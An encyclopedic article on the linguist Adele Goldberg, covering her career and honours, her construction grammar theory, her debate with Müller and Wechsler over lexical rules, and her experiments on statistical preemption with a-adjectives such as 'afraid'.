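# Adele Goldberg: from Berkeley linguistics to construction grammar at Princeton

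## Education, university posts and honours

Adele E. Goldberg (born 1963) is an American linguist, a professor of psychology at Princeton University and one of the main developers of construction grammar. (She is not the computer scientist Adele Goldberg, who helped to create the programming language Smalltalk.) Construction grammar is a family of theories about what people know when they know a language. Its central claim is that speakers learn grammatical patterns as they learn words, each as a form with a meaning. Goldberg has argued for this claim since the late 1980s, at first using analyses of sentences, later experiments with children and adults, and most recently tests of language models, the neural networks that learn to predict words in text.

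### From logic to linguistics

Goldberg came to linguistics more or less by accident. At the University of Pennsylvania she took every course she could find related to logic, and she graduated in 1985 in mathematics and philosophy. She studied philosophy because she was interested in the philosophy of mind, and mathematics because her parents wanted her to be employable, as she recalled in *Featured Linguist* (2020), an autobiographical essay for the LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists. After that, her only plan was to keep taking classes. The University of California, Berkeley, offered her a fellowship for its doctoral programme in Logic and Methodology of Science, where she spent two years. She found the philosophers kind and the mathematicians less so. One mathematician told the class to think of him as a fountain of knowledge and cupped his hands to show how they should drink.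 Many of the students who started with her, including all the women, soon left for other programmes on campus.

In 1987, Goldberg looked through the course catalogue and found a class taught by the linguist George Lakoff, who had just published *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things*. The class read the book together, and Lakoff's lectures covered linguistics, psychology, mathematics and philosophy. She writes that he seemed pleased to have found a potential "convert" from the logic programme.

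"Convert" was a fair word, because in the book Lakoff attacks an idea that a student of logic takes for granted, that a category is a set of things that all meet the same conditions. On that view, an animal either is a bird or isn't, and no bird is more of a bird than any other. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had shown in the 1970s that people do not treat categories this way. They judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. Lakoff built on her results and argued that many categories have a central case, to which the other members are related in different ways. The central case of "mother" is a woman who bears and raises a child. A stepmother may only raise the child and a birth mother may only bear it, so the different kinds of mother need not share any single property.

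Lakoff applied the same analysis to grammar, which mattered for Goldberg's later work. One long case study in the book deals with English sentences that begin with "there". Lakoff took the pointing use, as in "There's the bus", as central and treated others, such as "There goes the doorbell", as extensions of it that differ slightly in form because they differ in meaning. In his account, a sentence pattern is a category with its own meaning, and people organise it the same way they organise categories such as "bird" and "mother".

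The book is one of the founding works of cognitive linguistics, the movement that explains language by general human thought and experience. For example, people say "Prices went up" although nothing literally rises. A cognitive linguist would explain this wording by people's constant experience of seeing a level rise as a quantity grows, such as water in a glass, rather than by a special rule of language.

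### Construction grammar at Berkeley

Goldberg transferred to linguistics with almost no background in it. This did her little harm, since the department expected all its graduate students to take undergraduate classes. When she asked what the subject of a particular passive sentence was, her teachers generously assumed she was asking the more general question of what a subject is.

Two of those teachers, Charles Fillmore and Paul Kay, taught a course together on construction grammar, which they were still developing as they taught it. In Goldberg's work, a construction is a learned pairing of a linguistic form with a meaning or function. Examples include the word "umbrella" and the double-object construction, which has two objects after the verb and a basic meaning of transfer, as in "She gave him a book".

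Much of English is partly fixed and partly open, falling between single words and abstract patterns, and Fillmore and Kay were particularly interested in it. Their best-known example is "let alone", as in "He can't boil an egg, let alone roast a duck". The two words are fixed, like an item of vocabulary, but the expression also has a grammar. It joins two phrases of the same kind, normally needs a negative or something close to one, and ranks the two phrases on a scale, so if he can't boil an egg, he certainly can't roast a duck. Speakers can use it with phrases they have never combined before, so they can't have memorised the results. A theory that keeps words in a dictionary and syntax in a separate set of rules has no obvious place for such an expression.

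Construction grammar treats a speaker's whole knowledge of a language as a network of constructions, which include words, idioms and sentence patterns and differ in size and abstractness. An ordinary sentence uses several constructions at once. For example, "What did she give him?" combines its five words with the double-object construction and a construction for asking questions.

The prevailing theory at the time was generative grammar, which Noam Chomsky founded. It describes syntax by formal rules or principles and holds that people are born with part of this knowledge. A typical generative account derives "Is the kettle boiling?" from the structure of the statement "The kettle is boiling" by moving "is" to the front. This movement is a general operation on structures and isn't itself a unit of meaning. By the 1980s Chomsky had gone further and argued that names like "the passive" were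 only convenient labels for groups of sentences. He thought the real grammar was a small number of abstract principles that interacted to produce those sentences, and that idioms belonged to a periphery the core theory could leave aside.

The Berkeley linguists objected to different parts of this. Fillmore and Kay, like the generativists, wanted an explicit, formal grammar, but they thought a theory that could handle "let alone" would also handle the regular patterns, and not the reverse. Lakoff's objection went deeper, since he denied that grammar was a system separate from the rest of thought. Goldberg's work draws on both. Her position on innateness is as much an open research question as a doctrine. The Princeton Humanities Council, in *Adele Goldberg*, describes her as exploring whether people can learn a language using their general cognitive processes, without any prior knowledge specific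 to language.

Lakoff ran what Goldberg calls a "boot camp", in which students proposed an idea, looked for examples that supported it and then looked for examples that contradicted it. A dozen graduate students shared a drafty temporary barracks with faculty from several departments, and the linguists encouraged them to take classes in computer science, psychology and education. In her curriculum vitae, Goldberg (2016) lists work as a teaching assistant in linguistics, philosophy, mathematics, computer science and interdisciplinary studies, where she helped design a new course in cognitive science. Lakoff supervised her dissertation on the meanings of basic English clause patterns, and she received her doctorate in 1992.

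### San Diego, Illinois and Princeton

Goldberg has written that moving is the best way to grow as a researcher, because daily contact with new colleagues changes how one thinks. Her career supports this reasonably well, since the kind of evidence she used changed as her colleagues did.

She went straight from Berkeley to the University of California, San Diego, where she was an assistant professor of linguistics from 1992 to 1997. The linguistics department there had close ties to cognitive science, and she belonged to the cognitive science department's Center for Research in Language. Her colleagues included Ronald Langacker, a founder of cognitive linguistics along with Lakoff; Elizabeth Bates, who studied how children acquire language; Marta Kutas, who measured the brain's electrical responses to words; and Jeffrey Elman, who had trained small neural networks to predict the next word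 of a sentence and found that they learned grammatical categories in the process. Current language models are far larger than Elman's networks but learn from the same task. Goldberg's first book, on constructions and argument structure, came out in 1995.

In San Diego, she writes, she came to appreciate the evidence for a usage-based approach, the view that people learn grammar from the language they hear and use, and that this experience keeps changing it. A small example comes from her later study with Crystal Lee. English speakers used to say "uncles and aunts", Goldberg remarked in *News Archive*, her laboratory's page of announcements, but "aunts and uncles" now sounds much more natural. No general rule of English syntax requires either order, so if speakers share a preference that can reverse over time, they most likely pick it up from one another. She also began to take part in experiments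 in San Diego, something she had always thought important but had not been trained to do.

After serving as a visiting professor at Stanford from September 1996 to June 1997, she moved to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as associate professor of linguistics and a member of the Beckman Institute, an interdisciplinary research centre. (Her 2016 CV also lists her as associate professor at San Diego for 1997–98, which overlaps with the Illinois post, but in her 2019 CV her time at San Diego ends in 1997.) At the Beckman Institute she worked among psychologists. Kay Bock and Gary Dell studied how people produce sentences, Susan Garnsey how they understand them, and Cynthia Fisher how young children use sentence structure to work out what a verb means. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross worked on concepts and categories, the subject that had drawn her to Lakoff's class ten years earlier.

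By her own account, Goldberg learned at Illinois to apply the constructionist view to learning and language processing, and came to enjoy collaborative research. Nearly all her publications before 1997 are linguistic analyses, written alone or with another linguist. From 2000 onwards they include papers with Bock, Giulia Bencini and Devin Casenhiser in journals of experimental and developmental psychology. She was also one of seven principal investigators on a National Science Foundation grant for research on learning and intelligent systems, and one of seven on a National Institute of Mental Health training grant in language processing. She remained active in linguistics, and in 1999 she directed the Linguistic Institute, the summer school of the Linguistic Society of America, when Illinois hosted it.

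Goldberg spent 2003–04 as a fellow of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford and then joined Princeton. Her first title there was Professor of Linguistics, in the Council of the Humanities, with an association in psychology. MIT's course page for *Constructions in Context* at the 2005 Linguistic Institute gives the same title. About ten years later, she became Professor of Psychology with an association in linguistics. She dates the change to 2014 in both CVs, but her laboratory reported in its spring 2015 news that she was joining the psychology department "full time". Both dates fit if the appointment began during the academic year 2014–15 and she completed the move in the spring.

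The new title reflected work she was already doing. By 2014 she had published experiments on how five-year-olds learn invented constructions, and brain-imaging studies of grammatical patterns and of metaphor. The 2019 CV adds associations with cognitive science and with natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language and produced today's language models. She had already published some work in these areas. In 2015 she published with computer scientists on whether word representations that a program derives from text can capture the different meanings of a preposition, and in 2016 with Libby Barak and Suzanne Stevenson on computational models of how learners generalise a construction. Her interest in such systems therefore predates the public chatbots. In 2020 she said that Princeton's work in experimental methods, neuroscience and machine learning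 had convinced her that linguistics needs every available method, though she thought at the time that machine learning had also shown how much language learning depends on communicative goals.

### Honours

Goldberg's awards matter here mainly because they show that people outside linguistics noticed her work. Her 1995 book won the Gustave O. Arlt Award, a prize for books in the humanities, in 1996. From 2010 to 2014 she was a visiting fellow at Languages of Emotion, a research cluster in Berlin, where she studied the connection between words and feelings, according to the Einstein Foundation's *Adele Goldberg*. The fellowship was worth €600,000 over the four years and paid for her travel and for a postdoctoral researcher and a student in Berlin.

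In 2016 Goldberg received a second German honour, the Humboldt Research Award. Her hosts were Thomas Herbst at Erlangen, a grammarian who studies which complements English words take, and Friedemann Pulvermüller at the Freie Universität in Berlin, a neuroscientist of language.

The Linguistic Society of America made Goldberg a Fellow in 2014 and gave her the Fillmore Professorship for its 2019 Linguistic Institute at the University of California, Davis. The professorship is named after Charles Fillmore, whose course she had taken as a student. About 60 to 70 students attended her lectures, and it was her seventh time teaching at an Institute.

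Goldberg has served as president of the Cognitive Science Society, the main international body in its field. Biographical accounts date her presidency to 2023. The Cognitive Science Society (2023) announced Anna Papafragou of the University of Pennsylvania as its new president that August, so a term in that year would have ended by then. Under the by-laws on the Cognitive Science Society's *About* page, the governing board chooses the president from among its own members, and the person serves one year as president-elect, one as president and one as past president. The Cognitive Science Society's *Society Fellows* also lists Goldberg as a Fellow, along with Lakoff, Kay, Langacker, Bock and Dell. It lists Chomsky too, so being a Fellow does not depend on holding a particular theory of grammar.

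According to the same biographical accounts, Princeton appointed her to a named chair, the M. Taylor Pyne professorship of psychology, in 2024; its linguistics directory uses the shorter title, Professor of Psychology. On 22 April 2026 the American Academy of Arts & Sciences announced the election of 252 people from scholarship, the arts and public life in *Electing New Members* (2026). Goldberg was among them, and the Association for Psychological Science lists her as one of eight new members in the Academy's psychological sciences section in *Fourteen APS Fellows Elected to Two Prestigious Organizations in 2026* (2026).

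## The evidence from sentences: the dissertation and the 1995 book

In her dissertation, *Argument Structure Constructions* (1992), Goldberg asked whether the verb alone determines what a simple clause means and who or what takes part in it. The dissertation became the book *Constructions* (1995), which sets out a general theory and then analyses four English patterns, one per chapter.

Most linguists at the time would have said that a verb's meaning determines how many noun phrases appear with it. "Give" involves a giver, a recipient and a thing given, so "Pat gave Chris a cake" has three noun phrases, and general rules set the position of each. While still a student, Goldberg (1991) pointed out in *On the Problems with Lexical Rule Accounts of Argument Structure* that this treats a verb like a predicate in formal logic, which has a fixed number of arguments.

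English verbs don't have a fixed number of participants. A horse kicks, Joe kicks the wall, Joe kicks Bob the football, and Joe kicks his way out of the operating room. Goldberg counted eight such patterns for "kick" alone. Her opponents handled them with lexical rules, each of which takes one sense of a verb and produces another with different participants. Eight patterns would need eight senses of "kick" and seven rules to connect them. Goldberg also thought the reasoning was circular. Her opponents explained why "kick" appears with two noun phrases by giving it two participants, but they could only find out how many participants it has by counting the noun phrases.

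### How a verb and a pattern combine

Goldberg's best example uses "sneeze", one of the clearest cases in English of a verb with one participant. In the 1995 book, Sally sneezes a napkin off a table. A later version, from Goldberg's *Fitting a slim dime between the verb template and argument structure construction* (2014), is "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino". English speakers understand at once that the sneeze made the foam move. Yet nobody says "She sneezed the foam", so the verb doesn't ordinarily take an object.

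If everything in the clause comes from the verb, "sneeze" must have a second sense with three participants, roughly "cause to move by sneezing". Goldberg found such senses implausible. "Cough" would also need one for "He coughed the bug out of his mouth", as would any other verb that a speaker might use this way.

On her account, "sneeze" keeps its ordinary meaning, and the rest of the meaning comes from the caused-motion construction, the pattern in "Pat pushed the piano into the room". This construction means that something causes something else to move along a path. It has three roles of its own. The cause is the subject, the thing moved is the object, and the path is a phrase such as "into the room". To form a clause, a speaker matches the verb's participants with these roles, a step Goldberg calls fusion. The only participant "sneeze" has is the sneezer, who fuses with the cause, so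 the construction alone contributes the other two roles. The listener understands that she moved the foam by sneezing.

Other verbs bring more participants to the same construction:

| Role in the construction | "sneeze" (the foam off the cappuccino) | "push" (the piano into the room) | "put" (the book on the table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | sneezer | pusher | putter |
| Thing moved | from the construction only | thing pushed | thing put |
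| Path or destination | from the construction only | from the construction only | place |

If any verb could enter any construction, people would say "Joe touched Bob a cupcake". Goldberg listed that sentence in 1991 as a problem she still had to solve, along with "Joe murdered". The book restricts fusion with two principles. Under the Principle of Semantic Coherence, a participant can fuse only with a role that it fits in meaning. A sneezer can cause motion because a sneeze expels air with some force, but a sleeper can't, which is why "She slept the foam off the cappuccino" is hard to understand.

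The other principle, the Correspondence Principle, concerns a verb's "profiled" participants, Goldberg's term for those that are especially prominent in its meaning. Any profiled participant that the speaker mentions must fuse with a role that the construction also makes prominent by expressing it as a subject or object. If a verb has three profiled participants, one of them may appear in a prepositional phrase instead. Speakers can't normally leave out a profiled participant unless the context makes clear what it is. This explains some differences between verbs that mean nearly the same thing. "She ate" is fine but "She devoured" sounds unfinished, because "eat" profiles only the eater, while "devour" also profiles the food. The same reasoning would rule out "Joe murdered".

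Even together, the principles don't explain every restriction. Speakers can say "drive someone crazy", "mad" or "bonkers", but hardly "sick" or "upset", although the meaning of causing a change of state doesn't rule those out. "Donate" and "explain" seem to have suitable meanings for the double-object construction, yet most speakers won't use them in it. Goldberg therefore had to say that speakers also know a good deal about which combinations are conventional for individual verbs.

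### Baking a cake and making one's way

The double-object construction works in much the same way. Baking involves a baker and a thing baked. In "She baked him a cake", the construction adds a recipient and implies that she meant him to have the cake. "She baked a cake for him" does not imply this. Goldberg notes in *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* that the baker might have made it for someone else on his behalf, or might have planned to throw it at him.

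The construction also requires a living recipient. "She sent the Countess a package" is good English and "She sent the countryside a package" is not. Since "She sent a package to the countryside" is fine, the restriction can't belong to "send" in general. A defender of the verb-only view would need a special "send" that requires a living recipient, plus a stipulation that this "send" occurs only with two objects. Goldberg attached the restriction to the construction, so it needs to be stated only once.

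Not every double-object sentence describes a successful transfer. "She baked him a cake" can be true even if he never receives the cake, and "She refused the child a biscuit" means that she prevented a transfer. Goldberg treated actual transfer as the construction's central sense and these uses as related senses, as Lakoff had done with the senses of "mother". Metaphor adds further uses, such as "The music lent the party a festive air".

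The "way" construction, as in "She made her way into the room", is closer to an idiom. The word "way" is fixed and the possessive before it has to match the subject, but the verb can vary fairly freely. Ungerer and Hartmann (2023), in *Constructionist Approaches*, quote a news report that Elon Musk "bluffed his way through the crisis". The sentence describes progress along a metaphorical path, even though bluffing isn't a kind of movement. It also suggests that the progress was difficult. Goldberg traces that suggestion to "make", the verb in roughly 40% of the construction's uses. Someone who has to make a path presumably didn't find one already there.

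### The 1995 definition

In the book, Goldberg defined a construction as a pairing of form and meaning in which some aspect of either is "not strictly predictable" from its parts or from other constructions already established in the language. Ungerer and Hartmann think this may be the best-known definition of the term.

Fillmore and Kay's "let alone" meets this definition, since nobody could work out its grammar from "let" and "alone". But the definition doesn't require a construction to be rare or odd, or to contain any fixed words. The caused-motion pattern also qualifies, because no word in the foam sentence means "cause to move". And if speakers need that construction for sneezing, they can also use it for pushing pianos, in sentences that look too regular for anyone to call idioms. This is how the book took construction grammar "beyond idioms", as Pinheiro (2016) puts it in the interview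 *Adele E. Goldberg*, and into what generative linguists regarded as the core of grammar.

The definition leaves out phrases that are common but fully predictable, such as "I love you". Many researchers came to think that speakers store these phrases too, and Goldberg later revised the definition.

The book reached readers well beyond linguistics. It won the Council of Graduate Schools' Gustave O. Arlt Award, whose other winners include a study of silens, the part-horse companions of Dionysus, and one of journeys through hell in modernist and medieval literature (*Gustave O. Arlt Award Past Winners*, 2023). Translations into Japanese (2001), Korean (2004) and Chinese (2007) followed. In 1998 the *Journal of Child Language* gave 61 pages to a review and discussion of the book by 13 researchers, according to Goldberg's CV. Although the book consists largely of sentence analyses, psychologists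 had good reason to be interested, because if adults know hundreds of meaningful patterns, children must somehow acquire them.

### The case for rules that operate on verbs

The most serious challenge to the book is that lexical rules, properly stated, may cover the same facts. Müller and Wechsler (2014) argue this in detail in *Lexical Approaches to Argument Structure*. They accept that grammars contain some meaningful phrases, such as "Off with his head!", but deny that these can replace rules on verbs.

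They begin with the implausible senses. For "Mary kicked Joe the ball", they write, a lexical rule doesn't create an unanalysed verb meaning "cause to receive by kicking". It produces this structure:

cause(kick(x, y), receive(z, y))

Here x is Mary, y is the ball and z is Joe, so the formula means that Mary's kicking the ball causes Joe to receive it. The formula still contains ordinary "kick". Goldberg's fused verb and construction have the same content, and Müller and Wechsler call the two theories "indistinguishable" on this point. They also think hers is no simpler, because she has to record which verbs go with which constructions, and each such record corresponds to a derived verb in their theory.

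Their new evidence comes from pairs of verbs joined by "and", as in a sentence they found online, "She then offered and made me a wonderful espresso". Verbs joined like this normally take the same number and type of participants. "Offer" starts with three and "make" with two, so "make" must gain its recipient before it joins "offer". A lexical rule can add the recipient at that stage, but a construction that covers the whole clause would seem to add it too late.

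Goldberg replied in the same journal, *Theoretical Linguistics*. The "slim dime" in her title refers to how little separates the two positions. She conceded a good deal, writing that her older objections applied to rules that replace one verb with another, whereas Müller and Wechsler's rules keep the original verb inside the new one. But she thought the espresso argument was circular, since one could just as well require joined verbs to be compatible with the same construction. She also pointed out that listeners have only the whole pattern to tell them which version of "sneeze" a speaker means.

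Goldberg based most of her argument on idioms. To treat "look on the bright side" as a fact about a verb, a linguist would need a special "look" that requires a phrase with "on", containing the noun "side", modified by "bright". Ordinary verbs don't place conditions so deep inside the phrases that follow them, so idioms like this must be stored as phrases. The line between idioms and argument structure is also hard to draw. Ponies, for instance, "will eat themselves sick", but a large corpus of American English has no example of anything eating itself ill. She concluded that linguists should treat both idioms and argument structure as phrases.

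She also argued from the suffix "-able", which attaches productively to verbs that take an object. If a rule turns "sneeze" into such a verb, "sneezable" should be a word for foam that someone can sneeze off a coffee, but it isn't. Müller and Wechsler's rejoinder, *Two Sides of the Same Slim Boojum* (2014), shows that there is another explanation. "Put" takes an object without any such rule, yet "The books are puttable into boxes" is just as bad. English seems to resist "-able" on verbs that also require a destination or result. When a prefix gives "run" an object but no destination, the suffix works, as in a gaming forum comment that a zombie is "easily out-runnable". German lacks the restriction, and Müller and Wechsler found a writer using a German adjective that means "out-sneezable" to discuss whether people can sneeze out pollutants.

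Müller and Wechsler have the better argument on that point. Goldberg's answer about joined verbs also doesn't cover their example "The golf club requested and was granted a ground permit", where one verb is active and the other passive, so the two aren't in the same construction. Her argument from idioms is stronger, but it only partly succeeds. Müller and Wechsler agree that some idioms are stored phrases, but reply that others behave like ordinary syntax, since people can say "close tabs were kept on her".

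Construction grammarians are themselves divided over this. Paul Kay, Goldberg's former teacher, sided with Müller and Wechsler in his own commentary. Both sides accept that English has general, meaningful patterns that can add participants to a clause. They disagree about whether those patterns belong to verbs or to something larger.

Judgements about sentences probably can't settle that, because a theory with lexical rules and a theory with constructions can both be adjusted to predict the same judgements. The judgements are still good evidence about what English allows, so any theory has to account for the difference between the Countess and the countryside.

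Judgments about sentences are even weaker evidence about learning. English speakers accept "Tell me this" but reject "Explain me this", although probably few have heard anyone forbid it. In the book, Goldberg suggested that the causes were restrictions of meaning and statistical preemption, in which people learn to avoid one wording because they regularly hear another where the first could have been used, in this case "Explain this to me". She told Pinheiro that she had "little data" for either idea at the time. Asking adults what sounds right will confirm that they avoid "Explain me this", but researchers need to control what learners hear to find out what teaches people to avoid it.

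## The evidence from experiments: how people learn constructions, and the books of 2006 and 2019

Goldberg later said that usage was only in her "peripheral vision" when she wrote the 1995 book. Children learning a construction have to extend it beyond the sentences they have heard, or they would never say anything new. But they also have to learn not to extend it to sentences like "Explain me this".

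Adults don't do much to help children stop making such errors. Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, remark that most mothers who hear "Me loves you, Mommy" would probably hug the child without correcting the grammar. Innate knowledge doesn't help much either, because nobody is born knowing that "explain" differs from "tell". Even if "explain" carried a hidden grammatical marker, a child would still have to learn which words have it.

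At Illinois, Goldberg began with a simpler question, which was whether ordinary speakers notice constructions at all.

### Sorting sentences by meaning

In 1970 the psychologists Alice Healy and George Miller asked people to sort sentences by meaning. People were more likely to group sentences that shared a verb than sentences that shared a subject, so Healy and Miller concluded that the verb is the main determinant of a sentence's meaning. In *Constructions as the Main Determinants of Sentence Meaning*, Bencini and Goldberg (1999) compared the verb's influence with that of the construction, rather than the subject.

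They wrote 16 sentences by putting each of four verbs into each of four constructions. "Anita threw the hammer" has a plain object, "Beth got Liz an invitation" has two objects, "Nancy sliced the tire open" has a result, and "Kim took the cat into the barn" has a path. Participants had to sort the sentences into four piles of four by overall meaning. They could group the four "throw" sentences, for instance, or the four about someone receiving something. No participant sorted entirely by verb, while 41% sorted entirely by construction. The rest produced mixtures, but on average the piles needed significantly fewer changes to become a perfect sort by construction than by verb.

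The full report, *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning* (Bencini and Goldberg 2000), gives a reason to find this surprising. People tend to sort things by a single dimension, which should have favoured sorting by verb, since it is easy to see that four sentences contain the same word.

The result doesn't depend on growing up with English. Gries and Wulff (2005), in *Do foreign language learners also have constructions?*, found that German learners also strongly tended to sort sentences by construction. They also gave 64 students of English in Hamburg unfinished sentences to complete. After producing a double-object sentence, the students chose that construction again in 67% of usable cases, compared with 44% after a sentence like "She gave a book to him". Their preferences also varied by verb, matching how native speakers use the English verbs rather than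 how Germans use the German translations, so the students had apparently learned these preferences from English.

The sorting study is convincing evidence that people recognise meaningful sentence patterns, but it does less to settle Goldberg's dispute with Müller and Wechsler. Bencini and Goldberg compared the construction with the verb's written form, such as "threw". Lexical rules would give "threw" a derived meaning in "threw Chris the hammer", so people who sorted by verb meanings would make the same piles.

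### Teaching children an invented construction

To study how people begin to learn a construction, Casenhiser and Goldberg (2005), in *Fast mapping between a phrasal form and meaning*, taught children aged five to seven one that doesn't exist in English. The children watched a short set of video clips in which things appeared in various places, while a voice described each clip with an invented verb in an unfamiliar word order. For example, "The spot the king moopoed" meant that a spot appeared on the king. The children then heard new sentences in the same pattern and had to match them with new scenes. Those who had heard the descriptions could do it. Since the verbs were unfamiliar, these children must have connected the meaning of appearance with the pattern.

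Casenhiser and Goldberg also varied how often the children heard each verb. Some heard one verb in eight of the 16 clips and four other verbs twice each, while others heard the five verbs more evenly. The children with one dominant verb seemed to learn the pattern better. Real speech to children is similarly unbalanced, with "give" dominating the double-object construction and "put" the caused-motion construction. A child who mostly hears the caused-motion pattern with "put" can use the meaning of "put" as a first guess at the pattern's meaning. In the terms Goldberg had learned from Lakoff, the frequent verb supplies a central case.

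The evidence that a dominant verb helps learners is weaker than the evidence for the basic finding. Nakamura (2012) repeated the comparison with adults learning a second language and found no significant benefit for comprehension, according to FORRT's *Fast mapping between a phrasal form and meaning*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Adults may learn differently, so this doesn't refute the result for children, but it limits how general the effect can be.

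Casenhiser and Goldberg argued that general cognitive skills, rather than an innate gift for language in particular, could explain such fast learning, because people show similar effects when they learn categories that have nothing to do with language. That is reasonable for this one construction, which no child could have known before the experiment. But the children already spoke English. They knew that sentences describe events and that nouns pick out the participants, and the experiment can't show how they had learned that.

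### *Constructions at Work*

*Constructions at Work* (2006) used this research to make a general argument that people can learn grammatical generalisations using abilities they also use elsewhere, including forming categories, keeping track of how often things occur and working out what another person intends.

The book also revised the 1995 definition of a construction. An unpredictable pattern still qualifies, but speakers also store a fully predictable pattern, such as "I love you," as a construction if it occurs often enough.

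This made the definition about what speakers remember. A linguist who wants the shortest possible grammar will leave out anything that other entries already predict. Speakers don't have that aim, and they will probably remember a phrase they hear every day, even if they could have put it together themselves. The boundary is less definite, however, because the definition doesn't set how frequent a phrase must be to count as a construction.

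In the book, Goldberg returned to the question of how speakers learn the limits of a construction. She told Pinheiro in 2016 that she and others finally had enough experimental data to make her answer convincing. Some of the best data concerns a few odd adjectives.

### Why people avoid "the afraid boy"

English adjectives can normally go before a noun or after a verb such as "is", as in "the scared boy" and "The boy is scared". "Afraid", "asleep", "alive" and "afloat" resist the position before the noun, although "scared", "sleeping", "living" and "floating" mean nearly the same. Their initial "a" sound isn't the reason, because "the aloof woman" is fine. There is a historical explanation for some of them. "Asleep", for example, was once the phrase "on sleep", and English doesn't put such phrases before nouns. But few speakers know this history, so people must learn the restriction in some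 other way.

Goldberg's answer is statistical preemption. Suppose a speaker wants to pick out the frightened one of two boys. A child who has often heard phrases like "the tall boy" might expect "the afraid boy", but the speaker says "the boy who's afraid". The child can't conclude much from one instance, because the speaker may have had some other reason for the longer wording. But if this keeps happening with "afraid", the child gradually comes to expect the longer wording instead, until "the afraid boy" sounds wrong. Children probably stop saying "goed" in the same way, after repeatedly hearing "went" where "goed" would have fit.

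Boyd and Goldberg tested this with 61 adult native speakers in three groups. In each trial, two animals of the same kind appeared on a screen with different labels. If the cow labelled "asleep" moved to a star, the participant could say "The asleep cow moved to the star" or "The cow that's asleep moved to the star". Some labels were real adjectives and others were invented. "Ablim" and "adax" resembled "asleep", while "chammy" and "flitzy" didn't.

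Before the test, participants watched the experimenter do 12 trials, supposedly to demonstrate the task. Only this demonstration differed between groups. One group heard none of the invented words used in the test. Another heard two of the "ablim" words three times each, in sentences like "The pig that was ablim moved to the star". The third group heard the same two words equally often, but in sentences like "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star". English doesn't allow "the proud of himself hamster", so the speaker would have needed the longer wording whatever kind of word "ablim" was, and a sensible listener should learn nothing about "ablim" from it.

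The table gives the percentage of answers in which participants put the adjective before the noun.

| Adjective in the test | Heard no "ablim" words | Heard "that was ablim" | Heard "that's ablim and proud of himself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, like "asleep" | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Real, like "sleepy" | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| Invented, like "ablim" | 62 | 24 | 89 |
| Invented, like "chammy" | 88 | 94 | 99 |

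Even without any exposure, people put "ablim" before the noun less often than "chammy", so they were already extending the restriction a little to new words. Just six sentences lowered the figure from 62% to 24%. The effect also spread to the two "ablim" words the experimenter hadn't used. Participants put these before the noun 28% of the time, against 20% for the words they had heard, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. When the sentences included "proud of himself", which explained their longer wording, the drop disappeared.

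That last result counts against a simpler theory, entrenchment, which holds that people avoid using a word in a new pattern merely because they have heard it so often in old ones. Both groups had heard "ablim" in relative clauses the same number of times. Entrenchment also predicts too many restrictions. "Snore" is common without an object, yet a speaker can say that someone is "snoring his head off". Hearing "She sneezed", however often, gives people no reason to reject "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", because the two sentences mean different things and don't compete.

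Other experiments support the distinction. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015) asked people to rate sentences that used verbs in new ways. When people agreed on another way to say the same thing, they rated sentences with common verbs lower than sentences with rarer verbs of similar meaning. Otherwise, the verb's frequency didn't predict the ratings.

To learn through preemption, a child has to consider what a speaker could have said and why the speaker didn't, which may seem like a lot for a small child. Boyd and Goldberg point to a study in which 14-month-olds watched a woman turn on a light with her head. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her do it with her hands free copied her. If she had been holding a blanket around herself, most used their hands, as though they understood that she'd had no choice. Infants can apparently reason in roughly the right way about actions, but the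 study doesn't show whether they hear enough of the right sentences to do the same for adjectives.

### Charles Yang's objection

Charles Yang, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* (2015) that they don't. He searched about 180,000 utterances that adults had addressed to children and found only 65 that contained an adjective in a relative clause of the kind Boyd and Goldberg had used. These 65 clauses contained 46 different adjectives, so a child would seldom hear the same one twice.

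Yang then worked out what a child who relied on such clauses would conclude. Eighteen adjectives appeared in these clauses but never before a noun. Six do resist that position, but the child would wrongly restrict the other 12, including "careful" and "washable". The child would also miss nine of the 12 words that Yang classed with "afraid". And if preemption works in both directions, a child who only ever hears "green" before nouns ought to reject "the frog that is green".

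Yang proposed that children learn the restriction from sentences they do hear. People say "wide awake", "fast asleep" and "right away", much as they say "right here" and "right in the box". Since "here" and "in the box" don't go before nouns, a child who notices the resemblance can infer that "awake" doesn't either. To decide whether such evidence is sufficient, Yang used his Tolerance Principle, under which a rule covering N words can have at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. He found these adverbs with eight of the 12 words. The limit for 12 words is 12/ln 12, or about 4.8, so even if the remaining four were all exceptions, the child could apply the rule to the whole class.

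Goldberg and Boyd (2015), in *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, replied that five of Yang's 12 words, "across", "ahead", "apart", "around" and "away", aren't adjectives of this kind. They are words for places and directions, like "here". All five are among the eight words with supporting evidence. Without them, three of the remaining seven words have such evidence and four don't. Four is above the limit for seven words, which is 7/ln 7, or about 3.6, so by Yang's own principle the child should not generalise. Words for places also make a poor model for the restriction, since some of them can come before a noun, as in "the outside world" and "the down payment".

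Goldberg and Boyd did less well in defending their own account. They argued that Yang had counted the wrong thing. Any sentence with the adjective after a verb can serve as evidence, they said, provided that putting it before the noun would have suited the speaker at least as well. "Be careful" is no evidence against "a careful child", because nobody would say "Be a careful child" instead. They also thought his sample was too small. Yang's largest collection had 4.3 million words, whereas even children who hear very little speech hear about 13 million words by the age of four. Both points are fair, but their account depends on how often children hear "afraid" after a verb when it could just as well have gone before a noun. Nobody had counted this, and Goldberg and Boyd admitted that such contexts are hard to count automatically.

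Their best evidence concerns the age at which children learn the restriction. Yang had found no examples like "the afraid boy" in a large sample of young children's speech and inferred that children know the restriction before they are three. But the absence of such phrases doesn't show that children avoid them, especially if children mostly repeat phrases they have heard. Hao (2015) gave a version of Boyd and Goldberg's task to children aged six to 17. Those under ten put words like "asleep" before nouns about as readily as other adjectives. One would expect this if the evidence is rare and takes years to build up, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule that children learn as toddlers.

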